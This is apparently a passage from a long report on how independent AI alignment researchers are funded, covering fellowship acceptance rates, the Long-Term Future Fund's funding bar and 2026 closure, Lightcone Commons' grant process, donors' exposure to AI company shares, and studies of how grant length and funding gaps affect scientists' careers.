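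His experience supports the critics' view of isolation, but it is also the best objection to their advice, because he would happily have taken a job if anyone had offered him one. The fellowships that many people use to enter the field are still hard to get into in 2026. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of its admissions, MATS (2026). Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, typically accepts about 3 percent of applicants and says similar programmes accept between 1 and 5 percent. GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, an advertisement for a job running a fellowship in AI governance, gives an acceptance rate of 0.5 percent.

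| Fellowship | Places in a cohort | Share accepted | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 120 | 5.5% | 18 |
| Pivotal | about 25 | typically 3% | 33 |
| GovAI | 40 to 50 | 0.5% | 200 |

Fewer good candidates are left without a place than these figures suggest, since people apply to several programmes and some have little chance at any of them. The figures are also for training places lasting about three months or less. Comparable figures for permanent research posts are hard to find, and GovAI's fellows work on policy and governance, so its rate is weak evidence about alignment jobs.

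Rejection isn't strong evidence that someone would be a poor researcher, either. In three earlier MATS cohorts, applicants' characteristics explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in how mentors later rated them. A coding test helped predict who would get in but not who would do well. Mentors rated only the applicants who got in, so the analysis can't show how the others would have done. But it suggests that selectors miss some good people, and a small grant gives those people another chance.

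More money might not create many more posts. The employers MATS interviewed were short of senior researchers to supervise newcomers, and often couldn't take on more junior staff even when they had the funding. So they hired people who needed little supervision. Hobbhahn had answered this objection two years earlier by arguing that many fairly junior people could already mentor others, and that new organisations would give them somewhere to learn. He may be right in the long run, but for now a new organisation that needs an experienced supervisor has to recruit from the same small group of senior researchers.

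Good training can involve a lot of supervision. MATS's *Summer 2026* page gives a total of 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Few employers could match that, and an independent researcher whose only regular contact is a progress report every six months gets far less.

Wentworth is still right that organisations hire for their existing agendas. The technical employers MATS interviewed mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. MATS thought that training people to set new directions might be more valuable for the field, and most of the technical organisations expected to want more people who could do this within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. For now, somebody with an unusual idea may have to drop it to get hired. One person who replied to Hobbhahn was surprised at how few organisations would take on people with strange new research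 programmes, and saw the LTFF as almost the only alternative. But the fund had rejected their application after about ten weeks, without comment.

Some people work alone for more ordinary reasons. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, became independent because he didn't want to move to another city and few of the organisations that might have hired him accepted remote staff. New organisations in London and the San Francisco Bay Area would have solved his problem only if some of them had let him work from home.

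### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about what independent researchers would do without a grant. If a good safety organisation would hire them, paying them to work alone probably wastes some of their ability. If they would go back to an unrelated job, the grant looks much better, even if they would have been happier and more productive on a team.

Both sides also need to know how much of the harm comes from isolation and how much from short grants. Hobbhahn's imaginary researcher publishes an unfinished project because the money is running out. Another year of funding might have let them finish it, or might only have paid for another year on a bad idea. Gleave and Eth had read many applications, and their worries are plausible, but neither compared independent researchers with similar people who had jobs.

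The case for organisations depends on whether more money would create jobs that have competent supervisors, last longer than a grant, and still let people work on ideas their employers doubt.

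## How a shortage of money reaches individual researchers

Whether an independent researcher can continue depends partly on the quality of their work and partly on how much money the funder has when they apply. When donations to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) fell, its managers raised the funding bar, the average score an application needed. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 by August 2023.

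A researcher whose work the managers would have scored at 2.7 throughout this period could have won a six-month grant in February 2023, but would have been turned down when they asked for another six months in August.

### Who loses first

The fund based its fictional grants on real applications. One manager ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. Two managers then took examples from each funding level and combined them into the fictional grants. The table gives one researcher from each level.

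| Money for six months | Funding bar | A grant the fund could add at this level | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | A highly recommended graduate with a doctorate in theoretical computer science spends a year looking for ways that AI models fail | $55,000 |
| $1M | above 2.9 | Somebody with a machine-learning doctorate spends a year on a new approach to interpretability | $120,000 |
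| $5M | 2.5 | A gifted recent master's graduate spends nine months on safety evaluations with a senior researcher | $75,000 |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | A computer science PhD whose earlier grant for learning about AI safety had no substantial results spends a year on the theory of agents | $85,000 |
| $10M | below 2.0 | A junior software engineer continues alignment research at a well-known institution for six months | $40,000 |

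As money runs short, the people at the bottom of the table lose their grants first. Asking for less gives them limited protection. A $2,000 trip for a doctoral student to present a paper appears only at the $10M level, because the managers didn't think the research would have much impact. But the $120,000 stipend keeps its funding until the fund has only $1M left.

Zhang said the applicants he found hardest to decide about were typically students or recent graduates of leading universities who had shown some interest in the field and above-average but not exceptional ability. They might want six to twelve months' pay for a project that excited their mentor but not the fund. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. The increase in the threshold in November 2022 therefore meant that a typical newcomer who would previously have been accepted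 was now rejected.

People who needed a second chance were also at risk of losing funding. The computer science PhD in the table could get another year when the bar was 2.0 but not when it was 2.5. Short grants are supposed to let funders try people out cheaply, but some researchers need more than one attempt, and with less money the fund had to give up on them sooner.

The ranking is approximate. Managers mostly tried to judge whether an application would clear the bar, so they didn't score the obviously good and obviously bad ones very carefully. The examples also leave out much of what the managers would have known about a real applicant. But the scores were most precise near the bar, where a small change in the fund's income determines whether an application gets a grant.

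If the shortage had been so severe that the fund had only $100,000 to give away in six months, many of its managers would probably have quit, and the rest might have done more good by referring applicants to other funders.

### Why the fund didn't save for bad years

The LTFF spread donations over several months, so an unexpectedly large gift in August might also pay for grants in September and October. But it generally didn't save money from good years, which could have protected applicants in bad ones. Its managers planned instead to lower the bar for grants and look for more applicants after a windfall, and to raise the bar or send people elsewhere after a bad year for donations.

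One reason they gave was that they weren't experts on when money would do the most good, and thought donors should decide that by choosing when to give. They also said that a large foundation could invest unspent money more profitably than they could, and that donors had complained about funds that were slow to pay out donations. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, tried to make the best grants it could over decades.

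These are sensible reasons from a donor's point of view, but the policy left applicants with most of the risk. Donors who thought 2023 was a bad time to give could keep their money for 2024, whereas a researcher whose grant ended in 2023 still had to pay rent. A small reserve for renewals might have helped, and wouldn't have required the managers to become investment experts. They did say the policy wasn't fixed and invited donors to disagree with it.

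### The shortage of 2022 and 2023

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become a major donor to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022. In the appeal for donations that Zhang posted as Linch, EA Funds said the collapse probably explained much of the fall in gifts to its funds, partly because other organisations had also lost money and needed more from the remaining donors. It guessed that falling technology shares and cryptocurrency prices had also made donors poorer. People whom FTX's charitable arm had already paid worried that they might have to return money, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover some of what it gave away.

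Open Philanthropy, the LTFF's largest backer, changed its terms at about the same time. It had provided 40 percent of the fund's money in 2022, by EA Funds' count. In 2023 it replaced its fixed grants with an offer to add $2 for every $1 that others gave over six months, up to $3.5M. EA Funds wanted more independence from Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy wanted to limit the damage that either organisation could do to the other's reputation. The LTFF's chair, who worked at Open Philanthropy, stepped down as part of the separation.

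The new arrangement made the LTFF's income less stable, though more independence may have been good for researchers. Under the old arrangement, Open Philanthropy might give less if other donors gave more, so it could presumably also have made up for some of a shortfall. Under the new one, the fund lost three dollars for every dollar a donor held back, until the match reached its limit.

The managers thought the LTFF should make about $1M of grants a month. Over six months, with $200,000 for running costs, it would need $6.2M. They expected about $700,000 from individual donors, or $2.1M with matching, leaving the fund $4.1M short. By 13 September 2023, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1M. With matching, that came to $3.3M, or $550,000 a month.

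At the fund's average of $34,600 per grant, $550,000 a month pays for about 16 grants and $1M a month for about 29. Over six months the difference is nearly 80 grants, though many would have gone to projects other than independent research. By the fund's scale, $3.3M would cover everything at the $1M level and a little over half of what the fund would add at the $5M level. The gifted master's graduate in the table would have had only a slightly better than even chance of being funded.

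Zhang said in September that the fund was no longer very short of money for the period it had been worried about, although it could still make good use of more. But its spending didn't recover to the target. According to its next payout report, the fund paid $5.36M between May 2023 and March 2024, or about $490,000 a month.

Some of the applications at risk were very good. Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3M would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a fund manager. Donors would have to provide only about $430,000 of it. Many recent graduates of the MATS programme were applying for money to continue research they had started there. Their applications were unusually strong, and they couldn't wait long for an answer. Lawrence Chan, another manager, wanted to fund a third to a half of one batch of AI safety applications, but the LTFF was on course to fund a much smaller proportion.

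These statements come from an appeal for donations, so some urgency is to be expected. Habryka's is more convincing because he also admitted reservations about the LTFF and was unsure how valuable donations beyond about $2M would be. Both managers thought some of the people they were about to reject deserved support.

### Closing the fund while money was on its way

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed it in August 2026 because they no longer wanted to run it. The fund still had money, and they knew that employees of AI companies were about to give away a great deal more.

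Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF and stressed that he was speaking for himself, thought its managers could do more good in other jobs. The fund had relied on people who assessed grants part-time and spent most of their time on research, policy or building organisations. Small grants need a lot of routine attention, which suits full-time staff better. But Parikh thought deep understanding of AI safety was scarcer than time to read applications, and he didn't think full-time grantmaking would give people that understanding.

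He was also tired of working within the limits of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that ran EA Funds, though he thought its caution was reasonable. Some of his favourite grants were unusual ones, including grants to individuals, that took a lot of time and created legal or reputational risks for the charity. Over time he had begun to choose which grants to consider with those limits in mind.

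The grantees had to find a new funder, though none of this reflects badly on them. Someone who had built a good reputation with the LTFF over several renewals might now have to explain their work to people who had never read it. Many wouldn't have to start over completely, because Parikh and Habryka planned to assess applications for Lightcone Commons, the platform Habryka had launched in July. The LTFF also transferred almost all of its open applications there, with the applicants' consent.

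The managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining balance themselves, mainly through the first Lightcone Commons round, and give the rest to the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF). The TAIF's share was about $1M, so the whole balance was probably around $4M, which would have lasted about four months at the 2023 target of $1M a month. Habryka's company, Lightcone Infrastructure, waived its fees on the LTFF's money because he was on both sides of the transaction.

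EA Funds launched the TAIF with this money as a seed grant. The fund has a new head, Lowe Lundin, and plans to hire more full-time staff. It expects very few grants to exceed $300,000, and it has warned applicants that it will answer more slowly in the first few months.

Zhang estimates that the seed money would pay about ten people for a year. The founders want to raise several times as much. They have promised to publish figures on their progress every quarter, starting before the end of 2026. These figures should show how quickly the fund answers applicants and how much money it has to give. Both matter more to an applicant than the billions that other donors may eventually provide.

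### How Lightcone Commons splits a grant

Lightcone Commons does the practical work of grantmaking for donors, who keep control of their own money. It recruits evaluators to read applications and list them in the order they would fund them. Donors can rank projects the same way, rank evaluators whose choices they trust, or both. Each list also sets how much a project should receive before money goes to the next one. If two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

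Suppose a researcher asks for $60,000 for a year. One donor has $10M to give away and another has $2M. If both want to pay the full amount, the first contributes $50,000 and the second $10,000. If the larger donor is willing to fund only the first $30,000, they split that part into $25,000 and $5,000. The smaller donor can then pay the other $30,000 alone, bringing its total to $35,000. Fees normally add 2 percent for the evaluators and 3 percent for the platform.

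This arrangement has an advantage for someone with an unusual research agenda. At the LTFF, a few unimpressed managers could pull the average score below the funding threshold. On Lightcone Commons, no donor or evaluator can veto a grant, so one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money behind them may be sufficient. But evaluators don't have to read every application. The platform's staff read them all first and rate them from one to five stars, and one commenter asked whether those ratings would influence where the money went. An unknown applicant with a poor rating could have trouble finding an enthusiastic evaluator.

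If money ran short, donors and evaluators on the platform would not get as far down their lists, and the projects near the end would receive nothing. The effect would be much like raising a funding bar, although the platform has no single bar. Donors can also reduce their contributions or leave before a round is final. Once they lock in their decisions, they have two months to pay, and the platform permanently excludes anyone who doesn't.

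Individuals can apply from most countries, though Habryka warned that sending money to Russia or India was almost impossible. A researcher in India suggested a paid research contract instead of a charitable grant, and Habryka promised to look into it.

### Missing a deadline by one day

Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported in *July 2021* that the LTFF had switched from fixed rounds to rolling applications, which let people apply when they needed money. Lightcone Commons also accepts applications at any time, but its first round considered only those that arrived by 23 August 2026. Lightcone Commons planned to announce its first recommendations around 23 October and the next around 23 January 2027. Successful applicants should then get their money within a month, or somewhat later if they live outside the United States.

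| Application sent | Decision expected | Payment expected by | Wait for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 23 November 2026 | 93 days |
| 24 August 2026 | 23 January 2027 | 23 February 2027 | 183 days |

Missing the deadline by a day could therefore add three months to the wait. The longer wait is about as long as many LTFF grants lasted. If a researcher applied on the day a twelve-month grant of $55,000 ended and was next paid six months later, the grant would have to cover eighteen months, at $36,667 a year. With a two-month gap, it would provide $47,143 a year.

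Some donors planned to let trusted people make grants without waiting for the next round. These direct grants work as advances. If a researcher receives $10,000 in September and the January round awards them $30,000, $10,000 of that goes back to the person who made the direct grant and the researcher gets the remaining $20,000. If the round awards nothing, the researcher keeps the advance. This would be a good way to cover a gap, but Lightcone Commons expected to make few direct grants in its first round. In later rounds it hopes to give most successful applicants part of their money within one or two weeks.

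A commenter on the launch announcement complained that decisions would take two to five months. That would be correct if applications always closed two months before a quarterly announcement, and the average wait would be three and a half months. Habryka replied that the early closing date applied only to the first round and that later waits would average about two months. He hoped to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions in two or three weeks. If he succeeds, Lightcone Commons will be faster than the LTFF usually was, but that won't help researchers who ran out of money in autumn 2026.

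Few of the alternatives would have been easy to arrange at short notice. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* advertised a $1M round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000 from grantmaking.ai, a new public list of AI safety projects seeking money. The round's priority deadline was 13 July, before the LTFF announced its closure.

Lightcone Commons had expected to distribute $15M to $25M in its first round, and has since decided the grants and published a report on the round. The share that went to individuals matters more to independent researchers than the total, because organisations were competing for the same money. That share may be hard to establish exactly since, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, donors can choose whether to make their grants public and evaluators can choose whether to publish their rankings.

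### Donors who depend on AI companies

A researcher rejected by one funder in late 2026 can try several others, but the wealth of many of those funders depends on the same companies. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and the largest donor listed for the first Lightcone Commons round, led an early investment in Anthropic. Shapira (2026), who helps recommend grants for another of Tallinn's programmes, writes in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn is now one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

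Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Coefficient Giving's main backer, has also put Anthropic shares into a foundation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which covers a separate accusation that Protos hadn't verified, cites Forbes' estimate that he gave away up to 0.8 percent of the company. A 0.8 percent stake would be worth over $7 billion at the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May 2026.

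Much of the new money should come from Anthropic, whose seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that this would come to $37.8 billion at the company's February valuation of $380 billion. The May valuation would raise the figure to about $96 billion if the founders' holdings stayed the same. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

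Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person who commented on his draft got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. This is a rough estimate, but a one in ten chance would be high enough to matter to anyone planning several years of research. Chen also suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed to AI. By the time he published his questions in late November, Anthropic had gone public, so its employees could more easily turn their shares into donations, though the shares could still fall in value before they gave the money away.

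An 80 percent fall from the May valuation would leave the co-founders' pledges worth about $19 billion. That is still several times what Coefficient Giving has donated in its history, so a crash wouldn't necessarily leave AI safety with less money than it has now. But it may delay donations, which would hurt people on short grants. Someone who has just lost four-fifths of their fortune might reasonably wait a year before giving, and a researcher with three months of savings can't go that long without funding.

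Donors also influence one another. Tallinn offered $10M to the first Lightcone Commons round on the condition that others gave $10M. The other contributions on the round's tentative list came to at least $14.3M, including about $5M from Moskovitz. If Moskovitz had withdrawn, the rest might have totaled only about $9.3M, too little to meet Tallinn's condition.

One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That may be true for the field as a whole, but it wouldn't help a researcher who had given up a job and now had no income.

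The TAIF's founders want AI safety donors to spend more now, before the expected wealth arrives, so that good projects are ready to use it. They cite Coefficient Giving's decision to raise its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities, which help people in poverty, from $175M to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving called this a one-off increase and warned that the future money was "far from guaranteed". If AI safety funders also increase their spending now and the money doesn't come, many people who received their first grants in 2026 will be looking for renewals just as their funders have to cut back.

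## What short grants and gaps do to research and careers

A researcher on a six-month grant has that long to produce something worth funding, and may then go unpaid for two months before the next grant arrives. The short deadline may push people towards safe, quick projects, and the gap may push them into another job. The best evidence on both effects comes from American universities, where many thousands of scientists depend on grants and tax and publication records show what happened to them afterwards.

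### Long funding and risky research

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to pay for three projects. Its reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the money but strongly advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it instead. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't got strong results in time. He got them within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

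In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso thought that Capecchi might be unusual, and that most scientists would be more careful if they could lose their funding by failing. They studied 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research charity, appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared them with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and still needed grants from the NIH or elsewhere. HHMI usually appointed people for five years, judged them leniently at their first renewal, and gave those it dropped two more years of funding. NIH grants typically lasted three to five years, and funding ended if the NIH didn't renew them.

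HHMI chooses scientists who are already doing very well, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit of its support. To reduce this problem, Azoulay and colleagues compared them with prize winners, gave more weight to the winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and measured how each person's output changed after the appointment. They estimate that HHMI support led to 39 percent more papers, and 97 percent more papers among the most-cited 1 percent in the life sciences. HHMI scientists also had about a third more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had published before. A funder that only picked future stars would probably see fewer flops, so this is fairly good evidence that the support encouraged people to take risks.

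For about three years the HHMI scientists published no more than similar prize winners, and they pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder that compared the two groups after two years might have concluded that the extra security was a waste of money.

It's hard to say how much of this was due to the length of the funding, because HHMI scientists also had more money, better feedback and freedom to change direction. They published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Everyone in the study was exceptionally accomplished and had a university post, and even the "short" grants lasted at least six times as long as a six-month alignment grant.

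Still, the theory behind the study raises a problem for funders who use short grants as trials. In a model by Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists, a funder gets more exploration by promising not to drop people after poor early results, even if dropping them would by then be sensible. Short trials are cheap because the funder makes no such promise. A grantee who knows the funder will judge six months' work has good reason to choose a project that will look respectable by then. The funder may then learn who is good at quick projects but lose some of the people who would have done the best work over three years.

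### How much professors care about length

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to isolate the effect of grant length by asking American professors about hypothetical grants. They emailed about 132,000 people at some 150 research institutions and used 4,175 replies. Each professor read about a grant with a randomly chosen value, between $100,000 and $2M, and a randomly chosen length, between two and ten years. The professors then chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make from a list of five, which included working faster, taking on riskier projects and moving in new directions.

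Doubling the length of the grant that professors read about reduced the share who chose to work faster by about four percentage points, compared with an average of 36 percent. Length had no clear effect on risk-taking overall. It mattered mainly to tenured professors, whose willingness to take risks rose by about seven points more with each doubling than that of untenured professors. Myers and Tham suggest that long grants encourage risk-taking only when people also have a secure job or an established reputation.

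If that's right, giving independent researchers twelve-month grants instead of six-month ones might do little to make them bolder, because they would still have no job to fall back on. But Myers and Tham also suggest that professors without tenure may ignore the length of a grant because their university will judge them on its own timetable. Independent researchers have no such timetable, and for many of them the next grant renewal is the only formal judgement of their work, so its date could matter a great deal.

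Professors in the survey also said how small a longer grant could be before they stopped preferring it to a shorter one. On average, they would give up about $57,000 of a $782,000 grant for one more year to spend the rest. Without the most extreme answers, the average was about $34,000. They valued a percentage increase in money between three and four times as highly as the same percentage increase in grant length.

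This doesn't mean alignment researchers should be content with short grants. The professors were choosing how many years to spread a fixed sum over, whereas an independent researcher who asks for two years instead of one usually wants two years' pay. The professors also got only about 16 percent of their salaries, on average, from grants and other outside money, so most of them could still pay their rent when a grant ran out.

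Myers and Tham expected money to matter more to people who could easily raise funds elsewhere and less to people who disliked risk, and their results fit both predictions. Independent researchers usually have few other funders, which should make them value a grant's length more than the professors did. But people who drew part of their own pay from grants cared more about the amount. It would be fairly easy to ask independent researchers the same questions about grants of six to 24 months, with a stipend that rises with length.

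Only 3.3 percent of the professors emailed completed the survey, though their publications and grants were fairly similar to those of the rest. They were also predicting their own behaviour, and someone who expects to use a longer grant for riskier work may not do so. Even taking their answers at face value, Myers and Tham estimate that changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 percent would shift the choice of any one strategy by only a point or two. Going from six months to twelve is a much larger change, but it's outside the range they tested.

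### When renewal money arrives late

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied laboratories whose main NIH grant, known as an R01, came up for renewal. It included only grants that the NIH renewed, so every lab eventually got its money. In about a fifth of cases, the new money started more than 30 days after the old money stopped. Half of these gaps lasted longer than 88 days.

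The study used payroll data from 33 universities to identify everyone the labs had paid in the previous year, then followed those people through tax records, the census and medical publications. The sample included 4,200 people in labs with a single R01 and 13,500 in labs with more than one. The study compared people whose labs had a funding gap with people whose labs didn't, before and after the renewal date. The two groups had followed similar paths until then.

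In labs with a single R01 grant and no funding gap, the share of people with no job in the United States rose from 4.2 to 12.3 percent over the next five years, as students graduated and people moved abroad or stopped working. A gap added about three percentage points, but the effect depended heavily on a person's role.

| People in single-R01 labs | Added share with no US job | Change in earnings of those who kept working in the US |
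|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.3 points | −5% |
| Postdocs and graduate students | 6.1 points | −20% |
| Technicians, other staff and undergraduates | 2.6 points | −34% |
| Everyone | 3.0 points | −20% |

The estimated effects on faculty are too small to distinguish from zero. Professors ran the labs and wrote the applications, but the delay harmed the people they employed. A funding gap caused about one additional trainee in sixteen to leave US employment. Around 70 percent of those trainees were missing from the 2020 census, which suggests that they had left the country, and nearly all of them had stopped publishing or published less often.

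People who stayed in work were more likely to start a job at another university, and generally didn't move to better-paid jobs in industry. They earned less than people whose labs had no gap. This comparison includes only people who worked in the United States every year afterwards, so it could overstate or understate the loss in earnings. Tham and colleagues think it more likely understates the loss, because it leaves out people who stopped working altogether.

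In labs with more than one R01, a gap had almost no effect on anyone's job or pay. The head of such a lab can move salaries to another grant until the late one arrives. The small effect in these labs also makes it less likely that a hidden difference between well-run and badly run labs explains the results, since that difference should have shown up in these labs too.

Funding gaps of 30 to 90 days added 4.5 percentage points to the share of people without a US job, while longer gaps added 1.1 points, which could have been chance. The estimates are too imprecise to show that short gaps are worse, but they don't support treating a month or two without money as just an inconvenience. An alignment researcher might reasonably expect a two-month gap, which falls in the middle of the 30-to-90-day range.

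One explanation is that people leave before they know how long the gap will be. The economists interviewed six lab heads who had been through a funding gap. One had lost a technician who started looking for work when the money became uncertain and had taken a new job by the time it came. Another worked at a university whose union contract required it to give staff six months' warning if their funding wasn't secure. Universities sometimes offered bridge funding, but the lab heads thought it was rarely enough to keep people.

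### A lab of one person

An independent researcher is in some ways like a lab that has a single R01 grant and employs only its head. They apply for the grant, as a professor does, but they also live on it, as a postdoc does. When the money stops, their position is much closer to a trainee's, so the finding that faculty got through gaps unharmed is not very reassuring for them.

Several things could make gaps worse for independent researchers. The study excluded labs that lost their grants altogether, and only about a fifth of R01 renewal applications succeed in a given year. Independent researchers can also be refused, and when they apply they don't know whether a grant will come late or not at all. One lab head said that good people who lost their places got "picked up by other labs", but a displaced alignment researcher has fewer places to go.

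A gap may reduce alignment researchers' income less than it did the lab workers', because many of them can program and could earn far more in the software industry than they did on a grant. Those jobs also make it more likely that the field loses them after a gap. A mathematician without commercial skills might both lose income and leave the field. Independent researchers can also plan for gaps by saving part of each stipend, whereas a technician may learn about the lab's finances very late.

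Short grants also expose people to more gaps. Suppose each two-month gap drove out 6.1 percent of those remaining, the figure for trainees. Over four years, someone on twelve-month grants would go through three gaps and have a 17 percent chance of leaving because of one. On six-month grants, they would go through six gaps and have a 31 percent chance. The real figures could be quite different, since Tham and colleagues measured the effect of a single interruption, and people who have been through two may be better prepared for a third. Still, a funder might keep more people by giving longer grants, even if these had no effect on the quality of research.

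### Applying before there is much to show

Waiting for the next grant also affects what people work on. To avoid a gap, a researcher has to apply early enough for the next grant to start by the time the current one ends. Evaluators can consider only the work the researcher has done before applying.

| Length of grant | Wait from application to payment | Work completed when applying |
|---|---|---|
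| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | none |
| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |

Anyone who just missed the August 2026 deadline for Lightcone Commons faced a six-month wait. Somebody about to start a six-month grant would have had to apply for the next grant immediately, with nothing new to show, to avoid a gap. Most people would wait until they had some results and accept a gap.

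A researcher who needs results in four months will tend to choose a project that can produce them that quickly. They might run another experiment on a method that already works, or write up part of an idea, and put off a proof that could take a year and fail. This may be good discipline for newcomers, but it's more worrying for theoretical work, where it may take a year to find out whether a new way of describing the problem makes sense.

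Not knowing when the money will arrive makes planning even harder. If researchers knew it would come on 1 March, they could save for the gap, find two months of contract work or choose something small to finish. If it might come in February, in May or not at all, they have to avoid commitments they couldn't keep without it, such as renting computing power for a long experiment or promising a collaborator six months of work. Small projects suffer most. Waiting three months for approval makes little sense for a three-week test of an idea, so people will either do it unpaid or not at all.

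Some of the lab heads whom Tham and colleagues interviewed had adapted similarly, by trying to hire postdocs and students whose time in the lab would end around when the money might run out. One said it was hard to plan research when funding came in uncertain instalments. Timing hires this way is a sensible way to protect people from a sudden loss of income, but it means that who works on what, and for how long, depends partly on grant dates.

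### Leaving after nine months of funding

Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher, and described the attempt in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). He had a bachelor's degree in computer science. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, far from where most alignment researchers work, and didn't want to move, for family reasons. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn then applied to the LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund, another small grantmaker. Both turned him down, and he announced in March 2020 that he was leaving.

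Möhn had decided he needed $5,000 a month, partly because he paid his own social insurance and had to save for periods without work. If Christiano paid him at that rate, his nine months of pay averaged about $3,460 a month over the thirteen months.

He lost at least one research project. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams carry out research projects, had accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chosen his proposal for one of the teams. But he couldn't find the money to support himself during the camp, which was due to run from March to May. He also worried that he would forget the machine learning he knew, having already studied the basics three times.

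The projects he chose over those four years show how looking for funding or a job can affect research. In 2017 he began writing a planning algorithm in the hope that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports researchers, would hire him. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a nonprofit research group, and when it didn't hire him he improved some of its software anyway. With Christiano's money he wrote a program related to Christiano's ideas, and later ran experiments on what happens when the person overseeing an AI's training makes mistakes.

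Looking back, Möhn thought his biggest strategic mistake was aiming for results and a job from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 learning machine learning. He later added that he should have stayed in one area and built relationships with the researchers there, because each change meant starting from scratch. He also thought it might have been better to work on programming-language theory, which already interested him, than on the subject that seemed most relevant to alignment.

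Möhn blamed himself for most of this and said that people had treated him well. He thought his results hadn't been clearly good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and he admitted to wasting time until shortly before the end. A defender of short grants could reasonably say that this one worked, because for less than a year's pay everyone learned that he was probably better suited to software development, and he left to look for work he enjoyed more. He still did some work in the field, coordinating applications for the next AI Safety Camp between October 2020 and January 2021.

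It's harder to know what Möhn would have done with two years of guaranteed money. He might have spent the first year studying and produced much better work in the second, or he might have reached the same conclusion a year later at twice the cost. His account does show that a person can spend a long time trying to appeal to one possible payer after another and end up with less expertise than they would have gained by staying put. The lack of secure funding is partly to blame for that, even if he didn't put it that way.

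His experience also shows how a funding gap can end a career that was already in doubt. He considered going back to part-time paid work, filling the holes in his knowledge and trying again, but after four years he didn't feel like it. A short extension might have got him to Toronto, where he would have met the kind of people whose references he lacked.

HHMI gave scientists it dropped two more years of funding. An alignment funder could similarly soften the loss of a grant by giving established grantees three extra months' pay when it refuses a renewal. For somebody on $55,000 a year, that would cost $13,750, so four of these payments would cost as much as one new year-long grant. That is expensive for a fund short of money, but it would give grantees time to apply elsewhere or finish what they were writing.

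### What happened to people who trained at MATS

MATS has published the most useful career data. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) covers people from its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who answered a survey in 2024, 78 percent said they were working on alignment or the closely related problem of controlling AI systems, whether in a job, in an internship or independently. Fifty-four percent had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. At least three alumni were instead helping to make AI systems more capable.

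Only 46 percent of alumni answered, so there were probably about 157 in all. The share still working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 percent, if everyone who didn't reply had left, to 90 percent, if they had all stayed. It is probably below 78 percent, since people who have moved on have less reason to fill in a survey from a programme they attended years ago.

MATS told potential applicants for summer 2026 that 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and 10 percent had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. These figures are encouraging, but they come from a recruitment notice and cover people who got into a very selective programme and left with a mentor's reference.

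MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. The respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the survey. MATS had trained more than 450 researchers by the time of its 2026 notice, so perhaps a little over a quarter replied.

These figures are weak evidence about life on short grants. The 78 percent includes both employees and people working independently, and it counts someone who left a grant for a good job at a safety organisation as a success, just like someone on a fifth renewal. It would also count a researcher who had spent half the previous year without pay, as long as they were working when they answered. All the surveys took place before the LTFF closed, so they don't cover how many of its grantees found another funder.

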